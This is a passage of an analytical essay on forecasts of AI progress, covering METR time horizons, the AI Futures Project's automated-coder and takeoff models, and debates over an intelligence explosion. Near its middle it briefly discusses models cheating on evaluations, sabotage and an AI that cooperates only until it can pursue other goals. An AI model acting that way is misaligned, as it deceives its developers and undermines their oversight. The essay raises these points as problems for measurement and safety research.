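Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for thresholds like these fell from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even where the criteria included robotics. That puts them around 2030, about twenty years before the expert panel's conditional median. The two groups may partly disagree about AI progress, but passing a fixed list of tests is also a narrower target than doing nearly every task in every office job.

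### What METR's time horizon measures

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy presented the best-known early trend model in her 2020 report on biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with abilities like a human brain's, using reference points that ranged from the processing one brain does while growing up to all the processing evolution needed to produce brains. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, which gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. The model had no direct measure of what AI could do. Its reference points were also many orders of magnitude apart, and nobody could observe which one was right.

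METR, the AI-testing organisation, measures existing systems instead. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

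| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Above 16 hours, too long to measure reliably |

These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%, even if its horizon is two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is like a new freelancer who knows nothing about the project, so a person who knows it well might finish an "eight-hour" task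 much sooner.

METR (2026) reported that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

Extending this trend to a date requires choosing a target, and that choice matters as much as the growth rate. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach the working month in about two years and the working year in about four. At four months per doubling, it would reach them in about 14 and 28 months.

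The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most to forecasters. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

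Errors in the human times affect forecasts less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for those errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that large equals about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about eight months if each doubling takes seven months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger human testers, which could also change the doubling time.

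Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AIs to measure how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in the horizon may therefore have required less improvement than the graph suggests, which is a reason for caution about extending the trend.

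So far, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

Something similar happened with the expert panel's forecast for the more demanding 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the eighth wave began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. From 1.5 hours, even a seven-month doubling time would reach eight hours in September 2027, so the experts were implicitly forecasting a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters'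 date of 2028 was much closer to the trend.

### Whether the tests resemble ordinary work

A better objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions, and a program can check the result. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. The writer had expected a factor of about 4. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he doesn't see that gap growing quickly.

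Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is far larger and growing. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons others had estimated for the same models from general test scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For a scenario called *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

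Naam's ratios depend partly on the estimates, since METR's older tasks could no longer measure such long horizons directly. But OpenAI's own figures support his basic point. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on real research, when an older model had already passed 16 hours on METR's suite. Performance on real work is also improving quickly, but from a lower starting point.

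METR has responded by changing its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems by checking its answers automatically, but they can't do that for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

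### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts when an automated coder will arrive, which is a narrower milestone than AGI. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, AI improves with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The predicted date then depends on how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

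The group's first version estimated this from METR's time horizons alone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more anchors:

| Anchor | What the forecasters extend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding task that AI can complete | Nobody knows which horizon is enough, or whether any finite one is |
| Coding speedup | How much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies | Much of the evidence comes from employees' own estimates |
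| Revenue | The annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | Revenue also depends on profit margins and the computing power available to serve customers |

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow, so they set the current rate at fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder.

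They give coding speedup the most weight because its threshold is the easiest to estimate. An AI that could do all the programming would multiply the company's output many times over. It's harder to say whether the time horizon that matches this ability is a month or a decade.

### Kokotajlo's version in one line

The speedup method has a simple form. A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the excess over 1. Kokotajlo assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is

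months = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1)]

His median estimates are a speedup of 2x now, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, or May 2028 counting from August 2026.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Arrival |
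|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Speedup now of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speedup now of 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the forecast wait by the same percentage. The threshold matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current speedup also matters little unless it is close to 1x, because halving its excess over 1x adds only one doubling.

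The doubling time has the weakest evidence. In surveys, Anthropic employees reported a speedup of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. The excess over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3 in about seven months, doubling roughly every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt progress was slower.

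He argues that employees' tendency to exaggerate would affect the doubling time only if it had grown. This is right if they inflate the excess over 1x by the same factor each time. But the 1.25x was a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change in sample and statistic.

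Estimates of the current speedup also conflict. A METR study found a speedup between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. If 1.04x were right, the 44 months in the table would probably still be too short, because the employee surveys, which are also the main evidence for a five-month doubling time, would be badly wrong.

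### One model and three forecasts

The full model lets automation speed up AI progress itself and includes the time needed to retrain systems with better algorithms. Each forecaster chose his own inputs and then adjusted the result for what he thought the model left out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
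| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three roughly agree on the earliest date an automated coder could arrive but disagree widely on the latest. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of good training data might slow progress. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he also chose a later date, 2030, which he still thinks looks better. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

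Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three anchors gave him similar dates. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because one person chose the inputs for all the anchors. Each anchor also sets only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, while the same model determines how quickly effective compute grows. If that growth slows unexpectedly, all three dates will be wrong. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple speedup model's output before setting his speedup inputs.

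Kokotajlo's median forecast has also changed, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months to April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it had moved to November 2027. A forecast should change with new evidence, but one that moves two years within eight months is a poor basis for any plan that needs the date to be right to within a year.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

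The group can also check an older forecast, *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

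In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Their August update gives 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

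The scenario's authors graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affect the result. They dropped the older benchmark predictions from the August calculation. The estimate for AI's contribution to software research was especially low, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing when the scenario began. Among the qualitative predictions, the early-2026 chapter on coding automation did well. The mid-2026 chapter describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which apparently has not happened. Their largest numerical error was to expect AI to become more prominent in public opinion than a survey showed, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

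The scenario got 2025 and half of 2026 roughly right, which is more than most forecasters of AI have managed. This supports its description of gradual progress in coding, but the grades don't yet cover its later, more extreme predictions.

### The condition behind the dates

All the August dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. The forecasters had hardly considered such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none, although the group's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for them.

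Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that nobody tries to slow AI development, so the actual chance of an automated coder also depends on how likely a slowdown is. If there is a 20% chance that governments or companies hold development back enough to prevent an automated coder before the end of November 2027, his 50% becomes 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Because of the same assumption, his original date isn't evidence that a pause can't work.

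### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had unusual access to the company, concluded that progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

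Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now speeds up progress by 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. The 1.7x is for progress as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the 2x for programmers, who still have to wait for computers to run their experiments even if they work twice as fast.

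The November forecasts concern a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

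They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The expert panel's figures from the spring imply only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The thresholds differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap between the forecasts.

Much of the revision depends on one assessment that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. On the other hand, the model underestimated progress in November, as Cotra did in March and the panel did in May.

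### What would settle the dispute

Measuring the speedup directly would help much more than another survey, because it would replace employees' impressions with an experiment. A survey would show whether opinions had changed, but not which were right. METR piloted such an experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

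This trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds people up compared with working without it. It also covers only one task, with an easily measured result. But repeating such trials with each new model, on more varied work, would give the doubling time that Kokotajlo's calculation depends on. On his inputs, AI should be making programmers at leading companies about 6.3 times as fast by August 2027. If the excess over normal speed doubles every ten months instead, they should be about 3.3 times as fast. Researchers could distinguish between these two speedups with an experiment of moderate size.

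The other useful evidence would come from work that nobody can check automatically. If models begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, and succeed more often inside OpenAI on tasks that take people days, Naam's objection will be much weaker. If models keep improving at programming but their judgement stays poor, an automated coder could arrive when Kokotajlo predicts, while AGI arrives when the expert panel predicts.

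None of these methods provides evidence about an AI's goals. The survey definitions concern how well and how cheaply machines work, and revenue depends on what customers will pay for. An AI with the goal of helping its developers and one that cooperates only until it can pursue other goals can complete the same tasks and get the same time horizon. METR looks for runs in which a model got a high score by cheating in order to correct the score, though such cheating may also be a sign of unintended goals.

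The dates may depend partly on AI's goals. Halstead suggests that problems with alignment could become the main obstacle to an automated coder, since a company can't dismiss its programmers if it needs them to check for sabotage or cheating. If a company preferred AI to its programmers, we could infer that the AI usually did what the company asked. We still wouldn't know why it did so, or whether it would continue with more power and less supervision.

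## Whether human-level AI would set off runaway progress

Even if we knew exactly when AI would match people at most work, we would still have to forecast what happens afterwards. Progress might continue at its old pace, or AI might do so much of the research that each generation of systems arrives sooner than the last. People often call this runaway progress the singularity, but the word has several meanings, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

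### Three meanings of "singularity"

In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought that use the word. He gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive | Ray Kurzweil |
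| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict that future, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges until it hits physical limits | I. J. Good |

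The core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is predicting a world that would be unpredictable if the strong event-horizon claim were true. They are also assuming that chips will keep improving at a human pace after much faster minds have started designing them. Yudkowsky complained about people who blend the three schools into "Singularity paste".

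Forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive are based on regular growth in time horizons or revenue. That growth supports the claims about accelerating change, but it doesn't show that progress will outpace the current trend once AI does the research, as an intelligence explosion requires.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

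In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
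3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be AI++. Each has the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would all be defeaters.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious, but they make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. All three premises could be true even if superintelligence arrived forty years after human-level AI, which few people would call an explosion.

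The third premise relies on Good's reasoning, which has a gap here. Each machine could design a better one forever without intelligence rising much. If the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains after that are 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's. Chalmers closes the gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the dispute is about whether this thesis is true.

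Chalmers also distinguishes a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without necessarily thinking better. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so the infinite series would finish in four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop this, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits of speed or intelligence.

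Arguments of this kind have a poor record on dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky used the speed argument to predict a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. If human-level AI is now close, Chalmers expected it too late, since he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### A growth equation

Whether improvements run away depends on two quantities that pull against each other, how much each gain adds to research and how much harder it makes the next gain. Forecasters put both into an equation borrowed from the economics of growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a compact version, which one can rearrange as

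growth rate of S = (research labour)^α × (computing power)^ζ ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, or how much AI ability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, and ζ does the same for computing power. The exponent β sets how quickly new gains become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

While AI can do only some research tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the human labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). It doubles when AI does half the tasks, and rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. In a note on this effect, METR assumes that AI works faster than people, so that human labour limits research, and that f climbs along an S-shaped curve as software improves. The note took about 15 hours to produce, and its author warned that the parameters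 and some assumptions could change.

This version stops working when AI does everything, because it then implies an infinite amount of labour. From that point the researchers are AI systems, and their number depends on computing power multiplied by S. If computing power stays fixed, labour grows in proportion to S and the equation reduces to

growth rate of S ∝ S^α ÷ S^β = S^(α − β)

The ratio r = α ÷ β is the returns parameter. Growth speeds up when r is above 1, because each gain in efficiency adds more to research than to the difficulty of the next gain, and slows down when r is below 1.

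Here are three cases with invented numbers. In each, α is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Only β differs:

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
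| All ten | Under 3 years | 5 years | 15 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 1.5, the equation has S reaching infinity after 46 months, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow progress before then. When r is 0.67, progress never stops, but it soon becomes slower than people are used to.

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the runaway case is less than three months ahead of the fading case. An observer with imperfect measurements of efficiency could easily miss that difference, even though the tenth doubling takes more than twenty times as long in the fading case.

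Falling short of the threshold for runaway progress also doesn't rule out a great acceleration, because computing power can grow. In the slow case, with ζ at 0.4 and computing power doubling every year, software efficiency would settle into doubling every 27 months if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. If AI did all the research, the doubling time would settle at 3.6 months for as long as the supply of chips kept up.

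### Computing power, experiments, training time and data

The equation makes it easy to replace computing power with labour. With α at 0.6, ten times as many researchers on the same computers would make progress about four times as fast. Computing power may be harder to replace in real research. If a team spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast programmers can't make it more than 3.3 times as productive unless it redesigns the experiments.

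There is some evidence that chips are already scarce relative to ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026. In the following week, the processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed processors went to other models. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, and AI that produced more ideas would add to the backlog.

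Training time is another obstacle. A better algorithm helps with research only once a developer has trained a model that uses it, which takes months if the developer starts from scratch. In the runaway case above, the last few doublings each take about two months. A company that needed three months per training run couldn't use each gain before finding the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine this delay and the computing power that experiments require. They conclude that both have possible workarounds and that a runaway could happen without any additional chips. A developer might, for example, keep improving an existing model or do more of its experiments at a small scale. The second approach depends heavily on whether small experiments give reliable answers about large models, which is uncertain.

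Modellers have studied data less than any other obstacle. In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would push the forecast for full automation of coding slightly later, especially if developers can't rely fully on synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

If software improvements stall, AI could still help to make more and better chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: one in software alone, one that also includes chip design, and a "full-stack" loop that adds chip production. The wider loops would start more gradually because they involve factories, but could eventually become very fast. They would also spread power over more countries and industries than a software explosion, which would probably concentrate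 it in one company or country.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has written the most thorough critique of these arguments, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude greater than an average person's.

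Thorstad first argues that such growth would be unusual. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Quantities that seem to follow such a curve tend not to keep following it. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to centuries of accelerating growth, projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad concludes that advocates need very strong evidence that growth will stay fast through many rounds of improvement, not just evidence that fast growth is possible.

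Chalmers's evidence for proportionality falls well short of this. He cites Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person yet helped produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. I. J. Good's argument also falls short, because it shows that machines would improve but not how fast.

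#### Diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers won't help, because they would face the same increasingly hard problems.

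Diminishing returns are already in the growth equation, though, as the exponent β, and the semiconductor example suggests that β is small. If transistor counts doubled every two years, there were about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold fall in productivity over that many doublings means that each one took about 14% more research than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. If AI researchers had been running on those chips, each doubling of capacity could have doubled the research workforce. Doubling the workforce would have had to raise research output by only 14% to keep up the pace.

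The drug figures don't carry over either, because a new drug doesn't supply more drug researchers. None of this shows that AI software has a low β. Using estimates of how much AI algorithms have improved in response to research effort, Eth and Davidson find that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. These estimates are better evidence than a story about Turing, but they come from a period when people did the research. Applying them to a much longer run of improvements is the same kind of extrapolation that failed for world population.

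#### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A review he cites found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

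Whether performance appears to grow linearly or exponentially depends heavily on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is one. It isn't a neutral measure either, since Fithian found that a task ten times longer can be barely harder or much harder, depending on the starting length.

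Runaway progress depends on research output. A developer whose software becomes ten times as efficient can run ten times as many AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. The argument about linear results would be relevant if it showed that large increases in the number or speed of AI researchers add little to progress (a low α), but the chess and weather data don't measure that.

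#### Physical and economic limits

Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical constraints. An algorithm's slowest part limits how fast it can run. Eliminating nine tenths of its running time while leaving the rest unchanged makes it only ten times as fast. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push more energy through them.

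Advocates agree that limits exist but disagree about how far away they are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each feedback loop could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Even if those limits are that distant, bottlenecks such as a shortage of electricity or experiments could hold progress back for years long before it reaches them.

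Thorstad shows that the philosophical arguments don't justify confidence in a runaway. He also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but his evidence doesn't support this because it doesn't measure the ratio of α to β. He is also arguing against a very strong claim. Superintelligence, as most forecasters use the word, requires much less. It could arrive after a short burst of acceleration that ended long before the gap between AI and humans resembled the one between humans and mice.

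### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The most detailed forecast of such a burst is the later part of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It begins with an automated coder, which can write all the code but may still lack "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete |
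| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional, in nearly every kind of mental work |

Once coding no longer holds research back, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because research must still wait for experiments to finish. Better taste still helps by getting more out of each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone could sustain runaway progress, with computing power and coding ability held fixed. This "taste-only singularity" happens if AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. That is the growth equation's threshold with taste in place of the number of researchers.

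With Lifland's inputs, 38% of the simulations had a taste-only singularity. The median case had none, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the one before. In 17% of the simulations, each doubling took at least 30% less time than the one before.

The 70% figure had been the median in the model behind *AI 2027*, published eight months earlier. Most of the change came from a new way of estimating how fast taste improves, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Choosing a different historical comparison was enough to change the central forecast from a runaway to a slowdown. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted its forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when the automated coder would arrive. He expected disputes about how to model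 takeoff to matter more in the following year than any new data.

Lifland then adjusted the results for things the model left out:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

The larger adjustment is for AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. He thought these effects might make a substantial difference within a year. He also expected a project with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought that if the model was mistaken, takeoff would probably be slower than it predicts, but he considered the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger.

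Again with Lifland's inputs, the model's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about five years. So superintelligence arrives fairly soon even in many simulations without a taste-only singularity, because computing power keeps growing and coding automation adds a little. Anyone using takeoff speed to estimate the risk of catastrophe needs the number of years, and whether a mathematical runaway occurs is a poor substitute for it.

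In August 2026 the forecasters corrected an error that had made very fast takeoffs look too likely. Their model had assumed that each new algorithm improved AI's abilities immediately, ignoring the time needed to train a system that uses it. The new version simulates the leading developer's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasters warned that there might be similar delays they hadn't thought of.

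Halstead made his own allowance for such delays by giving each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months, up to the stage of top-expert-dominating AI. He also capped the slowest takeoffs, because the model still leaves out AI's effect on chip production. Each simulation had an equal chance of a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. These round numbers are guesses, but stating them at least lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from outside the equations.

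### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI research to its panel between November 20 and December 20, 2025, in the fourth wave of the survey. It chose them partly to learn whether forecasters expected AI-driven research to produce an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives these medians for the experts:

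| Quantity | Level when asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | – | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030, $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Share of new hires at big technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | Close to 7% through 2040 |

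The programming forecast proved too low soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems, a level the median expert had not expected for another five years. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had between them already solved three, which makes the error smaller than the percentages suggest. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

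The other medians do not imply runaway progress. A rise from $14.2 million to $32 million per employee over fifteen years is growth of 5% to 6% a year, which would be unremarkable for a successful company. The panel also gave only a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees each. The experts' median date for that was 2032.

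But a median gives little information about unlikely outcomes. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had a 30% chance could have entered exactly these figures, because their median would fall among the other 70% of outcomes. Asking how likely AI progress was to double in speed within a year would have been more informative.

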